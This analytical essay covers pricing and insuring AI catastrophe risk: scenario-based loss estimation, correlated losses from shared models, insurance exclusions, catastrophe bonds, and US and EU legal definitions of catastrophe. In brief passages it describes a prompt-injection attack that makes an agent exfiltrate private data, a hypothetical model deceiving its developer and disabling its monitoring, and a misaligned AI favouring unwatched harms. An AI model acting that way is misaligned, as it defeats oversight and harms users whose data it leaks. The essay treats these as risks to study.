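In the latest scenario, the loss estimates depend heavily on what the Treasury tells insurers to assume. In the U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026), terrorists blow up a cargo plane over the data centres in Ashburn and attack a large cloud provider with malware. A quarter of the cloud service returns after 18 hours, half after 36, three quarters after 72 and all of it after 168. The area lost on a recovery curve is 18 + 0.75 × 18 + 0.5 × 36 + 0.25 × 96, which is equivalent to 73.5 hours of complete outage.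 If every stage took twice as long, it would be 147 hours. Cyber losses, mostly from the outage, make up about $12.9 billion of the total. Insurers base their estimates on the recovery times they are given, and nobody in the exercise checks whether a cloud provider could recover that fast.

That figure also combines different events. The Treasury told each insurer to choose the cloud provider whose failure would cost that insurer the most. Suppose one insurer would lose $100 million if provider A failed and $20 million if provider B failed, while another would lose $30 million from A and $90 million from B. Their reported losses would add up to $190 million, although A's failure would cost them $130 million in total and B's $110 million. Unless every insurer chose the same provider, the reported cyber loss is too high for any single provider's outage.

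### Unknown probabilities and unknown events

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. For example, doctors know what liver damage looks like and what it costs to treat, but they may not know how often a new drug causes it. Carpenter and colleagues think AI presents a deeper problem, which the economists John Kay and Mervyn King call radical uncertainty. People cannot list all the possible events, and they cannot estimate the probability of an event that nobody has described.

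By writing the Atlanta scenario, the Treasury gave insurers a specific attack whose cost they could estimate. They still did not know how likely such an attack was.

People who rely only on past records tend to treat the worst event in them as the worst that can happen. The writer Nassim Taleb named this mistake the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet. Even if the risk stays the same, the worst loss of the next ten years has an even chance of being larger than the worst of the past ten. With AI, the risk may also be growing.

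In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware worm infected about 300,000 computers in 150 countries and caused an estimated $4 billion in economic losses, of which insurers covered about $60 million. For its 2026 report, the U.S. Treasury used commercial software to simulate a similar worm, with a set of policies modelled on those of 61 insurers. Insured losses exceeded $49 billion in about one simulated year in 1,000. That is roughly 800 times the insured losses from WannaCry, though part of the gap may reflect growth in cyber insurance since 2017. The simulation could be far off, but WannaCry gives no reason to assume that insured losses from a future worm would stay below $60 million.

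### Writing scenarios and pricing them

Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into three classes: observed, imagined but not observed, and not yet imagined. Their procedure is meant to move events from the third class into the second before they happen.

1. An agency, which could be a public body, a nonprofit or an insurer, writes a detailed story of one AI catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the specialists who assess risks for insurers, estimates how likely it is over a given period and how much it would cost.
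3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for catastrophes that have actually happened.
4. The agency combines all the estimates into one figure.
5. It publishes the story and the new figure.
6. It writes another story, and the cycle repeats.

The most useful stories include a step at which somebody could have prevented the loss. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and releases it in the New York subway. If the terrorist's questions had set off an alert, security agencies could have checked laboratories or warned passengers. Comparing the expected loss with and without the alert gives a rough estimate of the alert's value.

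To combine the estimates, the authors use a standard insurance model called a compound Poisson process. Catastrophes arrive at random, and each one causes a loss of random size. The total loss over *t* years is

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

where *N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes and *Z*ᵢ is the loss from each. They arrive at an average rate of λ per year, and the chance of one next year does not depend on how long ago the last one was. If the average loss is ξ, the expected loss per year is λξ. The authors' estimator adds this product for every observed and every imagined kind of catastrophe:

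$$\text{expected yearly loss} = \sum_{\text{observed}} \lambda\xi \; + \sum_{\text{imagined}} \lambda\xi$$

The rate of observed events is the number on record divided by the years covered, and their average loss also comes from the record. The underwriters have to estimate both the rate and the average loss for imagined events.

Suppose an agency has ten years of records on AI payment errors and has written two scenarios.

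| Event | Class | Rate | Average loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents send payments to the wrong people | observed | 2 a year | $5 million | $10 million |
| An AI system's error closes a major port | imagined | 1 in 50 years | $2 billion | $40 million |
| An AI-written worm disables hospital computers | imagined | 1 in 200 years | $10 billion | $50 million |

The exercise's method gives an expected loss of $100 million a year, while the record alone gives $10 million. Anyone relying on the record would probably have had no warning, because even if the underwriters' rates are exactly right, a given decade has a 78% chance of including neither the port closure nor the worm.

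The difference is much larger in the tail. With payment errors alone, the expected shortfall for the worst 1% of years is about $33 million, if every error costs the same. Adding the two imagined events raises it to about $6 billion.

An analyst without a formal program may still think of some of these events. If that analyst takes 20% of the imagined risk into account, the estimate is 10 + 0.2 × 90, or $28 million a year. The paper also covers analysts who get better at this over time, in which case the formal exercise has its greatest advantage in the early rounds.

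### When a longer list makes the estimate worse

Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who overlooks imagined catastrophes will get a lower figure than their estimator gives. This is true almost by definition, because leaving positive numbers out of a sum makes it smaller. Whether the higher figure is closer to the truth depends on the underwriters' judgment.

Suppose the port closure and the worm actually contribute a combined $30 million a year, but the underwriters have estimated $90 million. The true total is then $40 million. The paper's method overestimates it by $60 million, while the record alone underestimates it by only $30 million. The paper includes errors in the underwriters' loss estimates but assumes they average out to zero. It also argues that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios. That may be right when the bias affects which scenarios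 people write, but it does not follow when people overestimate how likely or costly the scenarios are.

Catastrophes that nobody has imagined create an error in the other direction, because the estimate leaves them out. If they add another $50 million a year, the true total is $90 million and the estimate of $100 million is quite good, but nobody would know that this was because the two mistakes had nearly cancelled out.

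The nuclear industry offers a rough check on estimates of severity. In 1957 and 1975, American government studies modelled severe accidents at a reactor near a large city. In 2024, the U.S. Treasury used commercial software to model sabotage at the Indian Point plant north of New York and estimated $240.8 billion in property losses. Adjusted for inflation, the two older estimates were about a third of that. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had cost about $191 billion by 2017, so the older studies seem to have underestimated the financial losses.

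The estimates of deaths were too high. The upper limit in the 1957 study was 3,400 killed, but Fukushima caused no immediate deaths from radiation. However, a government report in Japan attributed 2,313 early deaths among evacuees to other causes, including stress, closed hospitals and suicide. These are different plants in different places, and the Treasury warns against treating modelled losses as rigid estimates. Still, the financial estimates were roughly the right size, which is encouraging for estimating the size of losses, the half of the task that the data call already covers. The comparison doesn't show whether underwriters can estimate how often an unprecedented event will happen.

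### When the average has no limit

The estimator multiplies a rate by an average loss, so the average must be finite. Carpenter and colleagues assume that it is, and their results on how much losses vary also require a finite variance. But estimates collected by Chen and Wang suggest that losses from cyber incidents follow a power law with an infinite mean. The variance of these losses would then be infinite too, as it is for any power law with an exponent α of 2 or less.

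Suppose the hospital worm would cause a loss of at least $1 billion, and that larger losses become rarer with an α of 0.65. The average loss is about $12 billion if the underwriters assume that the loss cannot exceed $100 billion, about $30 billion if they set the limit at $1 trillion, and about $70 billion if they set it at $10 trillion. The expected yearly loss rises in the same proportion, even though the underwriters have no new evidence about worms.

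The paper cites other research that handles extreme losses with this family of models, but its own estimator relies on averages. In practice, the people writing a scenario usually set the limit, as the Treasury did by having the Ashburn outage end after a week. This makes the calculation possible, but the result is the cost of that scenario, and a longer outage could cost far more.

### Why writers and underwriters work separately

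Adding detail to a story can make it more convincing, but it cannot make it more probable, because more things have to happen. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a break in relations were. The second group gave the higher probability, even though both events together cannot be more likely than the break alone.

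Carpenter and colleagues want to limit exaggeration by having different people write the scenarios and estimate their probabilities. The writers can make a catastrophe as detailed and alarming as they like, and the underwriters can still judge it sceptically and give it a low probability. Suppose the agency adds a third scenario with a loss of $5 trillion. If the writers set its probability at 1 in 1,000 a year, it adds $5 billion to the expected yearly loss, fifty times the previous total. That might be enough for a regulator to delay or forbid the technology. If the underwriters set it at 1 in a million, the scenario adds only $5 million.

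This safeguard works only if underwriters become more sceptical as the stories become more extreme. The paper assumes this without offering evidence from real underwriters. It also considers the opposite case, in which the underwriters are as alarmed as the writers. A single exaggerated scenario can then cause a false alarm that an analyst who ignored imagined catastrophes would have avoided. This is especially likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute it.

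Separating the underwriters cannot remove the effect of vivid detail, because they all read the same story. An agency could measure the effect by giving half of them a bare summary instead and comparing the two groups' answers.

Detail also makes it unclear what the underwriters should estimate. The chance of a car bomb at that corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on that Tuesday is practically zero. The chance of a radioactive bomb in some American city is more useful, but then someone has to decide which attacks count as similar. If the port closure and another shipping scenario cover some of the same events, the total counts those events twice. The paper notes that the categories must not overlap, but it doesn't specify which details matter for the estimate.

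### Nobody knows when the list is complete

The model assumes that nobody forgets an imagined catastrophe and that the written account contains everything underwriters need. Publishing each story helps meet these assumptions, as would a permanent institution, the paper's preferred option. But the estimates can go out of date even if the stories survive. A probability that underwriters gave an AI-written worm in 2024 would be of little use now that AI systems are much better at hacking.

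The Treasury's exercise would not reveal such a change, because it uses a new scenario every year (Federal Register, 2026). The estimated loss rose from $1.5 billion in 2025 to $14.6 billion in 2026, but the two attacks were completely different. An AI version would need to give underwriters some of the old scenarios again to show whether a risk was growing.

Attackers could also learn from published stories. Carpenter and colleagues also worry that a misaligned AI system might prefer harmful actions that people have not yet imagined, because nobody would be watching for them. They suggest keeping some scenarios private, which would make it harder for different groups to build on each other's work.

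The exercise has a rule for when to stop. Another round is worthwhile if its expected benefits, including a better estimate and ideas for prevention, are at least equal to the cost of writing and underwriting the scenario. But the benefits depend on the next scenario, which nobody knows before writing it. The rule assumes that people have stable expectations about this, and the paper acknowledges that the assumption may easily fail.

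Even a perfect version of the rule would show only when another round was no longer worth running. If ten straight rounds produce nothing new, the list may be nearly complete, or the writers may have run out of ideas. The paper recommends using varied teams and checking how they come up with scenarios, but accepts that they may still miss some catastrophes. It leaves these out of the estimate, which therefore has no equivalent of the "other" row that Kaplan and Garrick proposed. It also warns that a team with a long list may become overconfident and underestimate how much is missing, while someone who has never tried to write one might assume that a lot is missing.

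### A data call for AI

In August 2026, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) proposed that the US government run a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. They write that existing war games about AI do not produce systematic estimates of the losses. Insurers have the statisticians and computing power to make such estimates, and are used to doing so with their own money at stake.

They also argue that the government can get far more insurers to take part than a private organiser could. More than 700 insurers may have participated in the 2017 data call, compared with 57 underwriting firms in a 2023 exercise by Lloyd's, the London insurance market. At least 90% of the relevant insurers respond, and the terrorism program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year.

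One objection is that an AI catastrophe, unlike a bomb in one city, could be global and set off others. Carpenter and colleagues reply that much of the damage would still be of familiar kinds. Insurers can reuse their estimates of the cost of a large cyberattack whether or not the attackers had help from AI. This reply is good for severity but much weaker for probability, because AI may change how often such attacks are attempted and how often they succeed.

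Their other main argument is that terrorism insurance seemed hopeless in the autumn of 2001 and is now a thriving industry. But once an attack is large enough, the government pays 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible, and the government's program excludes insured losses above $100 billion in a year. The industry's survival under those terms does not show that insurers can estimate terrorism risk well.

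They also expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears about AI by giving less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. The current data call cannot do that, because insurers estimate the cost of an attack on the assumption that it happens. Copying it directly for AI would produce an estimate of a very large loss every year with no probability attached, which could easily increase those fears. The new program would also have to ask for probabilities, as the original proposal does.

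The scenarios could be useful for planning even if the estimates are poor. The Treasury told insurers in the Ashburn exercise to account for customers whose backup systems do not depend on the cloud. If it ran the scenario again without those backups, the difference between the two totals would be a rough estimate of how much insured loss the backups prevent.

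## Correlated losses and the limits of insurance

In the terrorism exercise, insurers estimate what an attack would cost, but they may be unable to pay for the worst AI failures. Anthropic warned investors about this on October 26, 2026, when it filed for its initial public offering. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports the company's disclosure that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the "scale of harm" that AI incidents could cause. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) paraphrases a further warning that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm.

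The warning is weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. Investors can sue a company over a risk it left out, so companies have good legal reasons to mention anything that might go wrong. Risk factors take up nearly a third of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), starting on page 26, though the filing is preliminary and the company can still change it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, a professor who studies share offerings, as saying that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Anthropic's list is still unusually long, and *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts it at 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing.

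Capacity and expertise are separate problems, because an insurer can have one without the other. Capacity is the amount of risk an insurer can bear. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, explains that capital ultimately limits capacity, and that volatile losses force insurers to hold more in reserve. Expertise is the ability to estimate and price that risk.

### Probable maximum loss

Insurers estimate a probable maximum loss to decide how much capital they need. This is often the loss they have a 0.5% chance of exceeding in any one year.

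Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because its AI system fails. The average total is $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, the probability that exactly *k* firms have one is

$$P(k) = \binom{1000}{k}\, 0.01^{k}\, 0.99^{1000-k}$$

The chance of more than 18 failures is about 0.7%, and the chance of more than 19 is about 0.3%. The once-in-200-years loss is therefore $19 million.

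Now suppose all 1,000 firms use the same AI model, and it has a 1% chance a year of failing for all of them at once. The average annual loss is still $10 million. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other, so the once-in-200-years loss is $1 billion. Insurers use the term accumulation risk for the danger that one cause will produce losses for many policyholders at the same time.

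Most real groups of customers probably lie between these extremes. In the middle row of the next table, each firm has a 0.9% chance of a failure of its own, and the shared model has a 0.1% chance of failing for everyone.

| Cause of the failures | Average year | Once-in-200-years loss | Average of the worst 1% of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's own system | $10 million | $19 million | $19 million |
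| Usually the firm's own system, rarely the shared model | $10 million | $18 million | $116 million |
| Always the shared model | $10 million | $1 billion | $1 billion |

Adding a rare shared failure lowers the probable maximum loss from $19 million to $18 million, because the firms' own failures have become slightly less common and a once-in-1,000-years shared failure is too rare to affect a 200-year figure. An insurer could hold enough capital to meet a 200-year standard and still owe $1 billion. The expected shortfall, in the last column, does reflect the shared failure.

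Insurers can limit how much they could lose in one hurricane by checking how many of the buildings they insure are on the same stretch of coast. To do the same for AI, they would need to know which model each customer depends on. Customers may not know this themselves, because the model can be inside a supplier's software, and the supplier may switch models without telling anyone.

### Which conditions of insurability a shared model breaks

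Berliner (1982) set out eight conditions that a risk should meet before private insurers can cover it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses them to six. A failure of one model that all 1,000 firms use would break at least two of the conditions and strain others.

| Condition | Does a shared-model failure meet it? |
|---|---|
| The loss happens by chance | Usually |
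| The insurer can assess its probability and severity | No |
| Losses are independent of one another | No |
| The largest possible loss has a limit | Only through the wording of the policies |
| Customer and insurer can agree on a price | Probably not for full cover |
| The customer does not cause the loss on purpose or become careless because of the cover | Usually |

Independence between failures makes a large insurer safer than a small one. When failures are independent, an insurer that grows from 1,000 firms to 10,000 raises its average loss from $10 million to $100 million, but its once-in-200-years loss rises only from $19 million to about $127 million. That loss is then about 27% above the average, down from 90%. If all the firms share one model, the same growth raises the once-in-200-years loss from $1 billion to $10 billion, and the insurer gains no safety from its size.

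Correlated losses also raise premiums. Suppose the insurer must be able to pay its once-in-200-years loss from premiums and capital, and investors want an 8% yearly return on the capital they put at risk. With independent failures, each firm pays about $10,700 a year for cover against an average loss of $10,000. With the shared model, the insurer needs more than $900 million of capital, and each firm has to pay about $83,000, which few would accept. The insurer has to charge this much even though everyone in this example knows the exact odds.

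Past claims are a poor guide to future losses when AI models change within the life of a policy. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its Claude Mythos model to the general public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and Insurance Times (2026) describes the effects on the cyber insurance industry. An insurer that sold a one-year policy that March had priced it using claims from a period when attackers had weaker tools.

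Policy limits cap the insurer's loss on the 1,000 policies. If each pays at most $1 million, the insurer can't owe more than $1 billion on them, however much harm occurs. But the same failure can also lead to claims on policies that were never meant to cover AI. Leung and colleagues call this silent-AI exposure. An invented legal citation might lead to a claim for professional negligence, and a faked video of an executive to a claim on a crime policy. If a quarter of the 1,000 firms also claimed $2 million each on an older policy, the total would rise to $1.5 billion, and the insurer might not have included those older policies when it added up its exposure.

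Whether an AI loss happens by chance depends on the kind of failure. *Machine State of Mind*, a report by the insurance risk modeling company CyberCube, points out that AI can cause harm through false output even when it works exactly as designed. If a chatbot gives a million answers a year and gets one in 1,000 wrong, the resulting 1,000 or so errors are a predictable running cost, and insurance would be a slow way to pay for them. A sudden failure of the whole model is closer to an ordinary accident.

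Leung and colleagues examine a harder case, the "lethal trifecta", in which an AI agent can read private data, take in content from untrusted sources and send messages to the outside world. An attacker can hide instructions in that content to make the agent send the data out. Leung and colleagues conclude that such a system needs better controls before anyone insures it. They regard deliberate wrongdoing, such as a company lying about its use of AI, as a problem insurers have long known. In their view, the dependence of many firms on a few foundation models (large general models on which other companies build their products) is the only genuinely new case at the edge of what private insurance can handle. An error in one of these models could hit many insurers in the same week, and they would all turn to the same reinsurers.

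### What insurers exclude and what they sell

Leung and colleagues sorted 26 insurance products, policy types and exclusions by what insurers publicly say about them. Fourteen expressly cover some AI risk. Six are older types of policy, such as cyber, crime and professional liability insurance, that may cover AI losses without mentioning them. The other six are exclusions or expected exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has written an exclusion that removes claims "arising out of generative artificial intelligence" from general liability policies. Some insurers have gone further and filed absolute exclusions for several types of policy.

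The specialist products cover particular kinds of failure. Since 2018 the reinsurer Munich Re has insured companies against model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy when the world no longer resembles a model's training data. Armilla's product, launched in April 2025 with the backing of Lloyd's, emphasises false output and broader liability. Coalition covers the response to deepfakes, and Apollo ibott is involved in a programme for Uber's autonomous vehicles. Most of these losses can happen to one customer without happening to all the others.

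The count of fourteen products gives little indication of how much money is available. Leung and colleagues treated a risk as covered if a product's public description named it, even without seeing the contract. They call the result an upper bound on the cover they could observe, since payment depends on the policy's exact wording and limits. They also describe some older policies as "silent", although a court might well decide that those policies do pay.

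Published figures suggest that insurers cap cover for the largest AI developers well below what a single dispute can cost. Semafor reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained some cover for emerging AI risks through the insurance broker Aon. Accounts of the amount differed, but it was at most about $300 million. That is a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors to settle a copyright case, which was an ordinary lawsuit rather than a catastrophe. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover the settlement.

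Capping payouts is a natural response to accumulation. An insurer with $19 million to pay claims can cover 1,000 independent firms for the full $1 million each and expect to fall short less than once in 200 years. If the firms share a model and could all suffer losses at once, the insurer can promise the full amount to only 19 of them, or it can cover all 1,000 for $19,000 each, which leaves every firm to bear 98% of its own loss.

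Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without a fixed limit. A developer that makes such promises to many customers acts much like an insurer. If one defect in its model harmed all of them, the claims would arrive together, probably while the developer was also losing revenue. The promises move the accumulation risk from customers to the developer without reducing it.

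### A real tail or missing data

One explanation for the exclusions is that insurers have noticed a real danger of very large losses. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the *Financial Times*, as quoted by Leung and colleagues, that insurers might absorb a very large loss at one company but could not readily price an AI provider's mistake that created "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" across many customers. Intelligent Insurer's *Anthropic's Mythos a 'real, current threat' to the cyber market* reports a similar warning from the chief executive of the insurer Arch, who thinks Mythos could greatly increase the speed, scale and systemic nature of cyber losses without necessarily making cyber insurance unviable. Both know the business well, but they also sell insurance or advise its buyers, so they may benefit if customers worry more about the risk.

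The other explanation is that insurers are avoiding a risk they can't yet measure. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, stresses that insurers lack data on how often AI losses occur and how large they are, which they need to set any price. Cyber insurers also lacked data at first. LawAI explains that most organisations did not have to report ransomware or espionage, and kept quiet for fear of lawsuits and damage to their reputations. According to Semafor, cyber insurers suffered heavy losses in the 2010s but largely adapted by raising prices, narrowing their cover and building better risk models.

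Exclusions can also be part of that adaptation. After the NotPetya malware attack of 2017, insurers discovered that many policies might cover cyberattacks without mentioning them. Lloyd's then required certain property insurance contracts to state by 2020 whether they covered cyber losses. An insurer that removes AI from its general policies may be preparing to sell the cover separately at a suitable price, though customers may be unable to find a replacement in the meantime.

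Both explanations probably apply, but to different parts of the market. Fear of shared failures does not fully explain blanket exclusions of generative AI, because these exclusions also rule out small, unrelated claims. Uncertain wording and a lack of data explain them better. Those two factors explain less well why insurers hesitate to cover the failure of a shared model, since more claims data would not make those losses independent.

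More data could also mislead an insurer. If the 1,000 firms always fail together, with a 1% chance each year, the insurer has a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. It might conclude that AI is very safe and lower its prices. In the middle case from the earlier table, the chance of seeing no shared failure in ten years is 99%. The records would then look almost the same as if every failure were independent, so the insurer would learn almost nothing about the $1 billion loss, even though it would learn a lot about ordinary ones.

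Even if an insurer excludes a risk because it fears extreme losses, the exclusion does not show how large those losses could be. An insurer with $19 million will refuse to cover a possible loss of either $1 billion or $1 trillion. At most, its refusal shows that it thinks the loss could be more than it can afford.

### What the proposed remedies would reveal

CSIS recommends starting with a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the one American pilots and air traffic controllers use to report safety problems. It considers this the cheapest of its four proposals and the one the others depend on. The database would help insurers price common losses, such as those from wrong answers and failed software. If it also recorded which model was involved, a cluster of small failures at many firms on the same day would show how far those firms depend on each other before a large failure did.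 But it could not provide the frequency of a catastrophe that has not yet happened.

CSIS also proposes a staged government backstop for catastrophic, correlated losses that private insurers can't absorb. It would follow the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents, under which reactor operators buy private insurance and share any costs above that coverage. For AI, private insurers might pay the first $50 million of a loss, developers together the next $200 million, and the government the rest. The government would then pay $750 million of a $1 billion loss and $9.75 billion of a $10 billion loss.

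Such a scheme could make cover available quickly, but it would reveal little about the tail. The private insurers and the developers would pay the same $250 million in both cases, so they would have no reason to find out which was more likely. The point at which the government took over would depend on how much insurers were willing to bear, and perhaps on how well they had negotiated. The government could learn more by charging for its layer, since it would have to estimate the losses to set the fee. If it charged nothing, developers would also have less reason to prevent the largest failures.

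Catastrophe bonds would put a price on the risk of the most extreme AI losses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes them because AI lacks the stable record of damage that conventional insurance requires, and because losses from a catastrophe could exceed any single insurer's capital and strain reinsurers too. Investors in a catastrophe bond put money into a fund and receive a high rate of interest. If a specified disaster happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money. Otherwise they get it back. Because the money is in the fund from the start, the cover does not depend on an insurer surviving the disaster.

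Suppose investors in a one-year, $100 million bond would lose everything if AI losses that year exceeded $1 billion, and they demand $3 million more than a safe loan would pay. If they wanted only to break even, they would be putting the chance of such losses at about 3%. Most investors also want a reward for taking the risk, so their real estimate is lower, perhaps 2%.

The price of one bond implies only the chance that losses will pass one threshold, but the prices of several bonds with different thresholds could show how fast that chance falls as losses grow. If they implied a 2% chance of losses above $1 billion, 0.45% above $10 billion and 0.1% above $100 billion, the risk would fall about as slowly as it does in the cyber losses that Chen and Wang describe. None of the other remedies would give such a direct estimate of that rate.

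The estimate would still be an opinion, because investors have no record of AI catastrophes either, and a few optimistic buyers could set the price in a small market. Investors might also demand extra interest because an AI catastrophe could bring down their other investments at the same time. That extra interest would make the disaster look more likely than they believe it is. No bond can measure the "existential risks" that Anthropic lists in its filing, because nobody expects to collect interest or repay a debt after human extinction.

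Cloud outages provide data on actual losses. CyberCube notes that AI, like cyber risk, has single points of failure, where many organisations depend on one supplier. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, without any attacker. From events like this, insurers can learn how many customers one supplier's failure affects, what an hour of downtime costs each of them and how many have a substitute ready. They could then apply those figures to an AI model that stops working.

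The comparison with cloud outages is much less useful for a model that keeps working but gives wrong answers. Suppose a firm loses $10,000 an hour when its AI system is down, so an eight-hour outage costs it $80,000. If the system instead makes bad decisions that cost $1,000 an hour, and nobody notices for 30 days, the firm loses $720,000. People notice cloud outages within minutes, so those outages provide no evidence about how long such a failure would go unnoticed.

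Insured losses are also a poor measure of total losses. Insurers covered only about 1.5% of the damage from the WannaCry worm. A model of AI failures based only on insurance claims could therefore greatly underestimate total losses, even if it predicted the claims perfectly.

### What a payout can repair

Insurance is a form of absorption because it lets a firm keep operating after a loss that would otherwise close it. A firm with $400,000 in the bank cannot survive a $1 million loss on its own, but if it is fully insured and the insurer pays promptly, it can repair its systems, pay its staff and continue. The policy doesn't prevent the AI system from failing, but it reduces the financial damage and may shorten the recovery.

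Insurance works only if the insurer can pay. Suppose the insurer of the 1,000 firms has $100 million. If 19 of them fail in a bad year, all 19 receive their $1 million. If the shared model fails for everyone, the insurer can pay only ten cents for each dollar of loss. A firm with $400,000 in the bank receives $100,000 and still goes bankrupt, as does every other firm in the same position. The firms would also compete for the same specialists to repair their systems, so their money might buy less.

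A full insurance payout does not repair every harm. If an AI failure disables a hospital's computers, insurance can pay for new ones and for a settlement with the families of patients who died, but it cannot bring the patients back. If an agent deletes the only copy of a set of research records, a policy may pay to repeat any work that can be repeated, but observations of a past event are lost. Two failures that each cost insurers $10 million can therefore differ greatly in severity, depending on whether the victims had backups and whether anyone was hurt.

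Insurers can do more about this kind of harm before it happens. LawAI points out that once insurers have sold a policy, they profit from any reduction in risk, which is why car insurers have paid for safety research and installed devices that monitor driving. An insurer of AI agents could refuse to cover a company that had no separate backups, or charge less to one that regularly tested whether it could restore them.

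## How laws and incident records define a catastrophe

Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have each adopted a definition of catastrophe that applies to every developer. These definitions determine which worst cases a company must assess before it releases a model and which failures it must report afterwards.

### The legal definitions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has applied since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful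 human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. The law covers only frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it excludes even highly capable models trained with less computation.

Lost share value does not count as property damage. If an AI-run attack destroyed $200 million of a company's equipment and its market value then fell by $5 billion, only the $200 million would count, which is well short of the threshold.

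New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the amended version became law on March 27, 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill that lawmakers passed in June 2025 set the threshold for a catastrophe at 100 victims, as Kiowa County Press' *California, New York could become first states* reported. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced this with California's definition, almost word for word. The change halved the threshold, apparently to match California and not because anyone had re-estimated the danger.

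The two states still differ on how quickly developers must report. A developer in California has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* allows 72 hours, starting when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If a developer has grounds for a reasonable belief on day 5 but no proof until day 20, New York's deadline is day 8 and California's is probably day 35. The governor had proposed California's 15 days, but legislators insisted on the shorter period, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Both states set a 24-hour limit if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

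The EU's AI Act has a much lower threshold and a looser causal test. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition, defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" a single death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to report these incidents.

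The Act deals separately with "systemic risk" from the most capable general-purpose models. It defines this as a risk of significant effects on health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale, but sets no threshold for deaths or financial loss. Developers can meet their duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which gives them 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025).

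| | California and New York | EU, serious incident | EU, systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Deaths, serious injuries, property damage | Deaths, health, infrastructure, rights, property, environment | Health, safety, security, rights, society |
| Size | More than 50 people or $1 billion, in a single incident | One death is enough | No figure |
| Causal test | The model materially contributes, in one of three ways | The system leads to the harm, directly or indirectly | The risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities |
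| Usual deadline | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Start | January 2026 and January 2027 | High-risk rules begin in December 2027 and August 2028 | August 2025 |

Amendments that the EU adopted in the summer of 2026 set the late dates for high-risk systems. They postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty in Article 73 probably has little effect yet, even though they did not postpone that article. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on the duty but had not issued a final version when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reviewed the changes.

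### One failure under different laws

If an AI system controlling a city's traffic lights turned two crossing roads green at once in 2028 and a driver died, EU law would give the provider at most ten days to report it. One death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe under California's SB 53. Even a coach collision that killed 60 people would probably not qualify, because a wrong signal is neither help with a weapon nor an escape from anyone's control, and causing death by mistake is not on the law's list of crimes. SB 53 does require a report of any death from "loss of control" of a frontier model, but it doesn't define the phrase, and an ordinary malfunction in a system that an engineer can switch off seems unlikely to count.

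Conversely, suppose a model in normal use deceives its developer and disables the software that monitors it, but harms nobody. If this demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, the developer has to report it to California. But it is not a serious incident under Article 3, because none of the harms listed there has occurred.

Slow harms are harder to fit into any of these definitions. Suppose 50 million people ask a chatbot about their symptoms, and its answers are slightly too reassuring, so some of them see a doctor too late. Each year 5,500 of these people die of a certain disease, when 5,000 would have died without the chatbot. The extra 500 deaths are ten times California's figure, but they happen one at a time in different places, not in a single incident. A family couldn't tell whether the chatbot was to blame, since the chance that it caused any one of the 5,500 deaths is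 only 1 in 11. The European phrase "directly or indirectly" is broad enough to cover such deaths, but somebody first has to connect a particular death with the chatbot.

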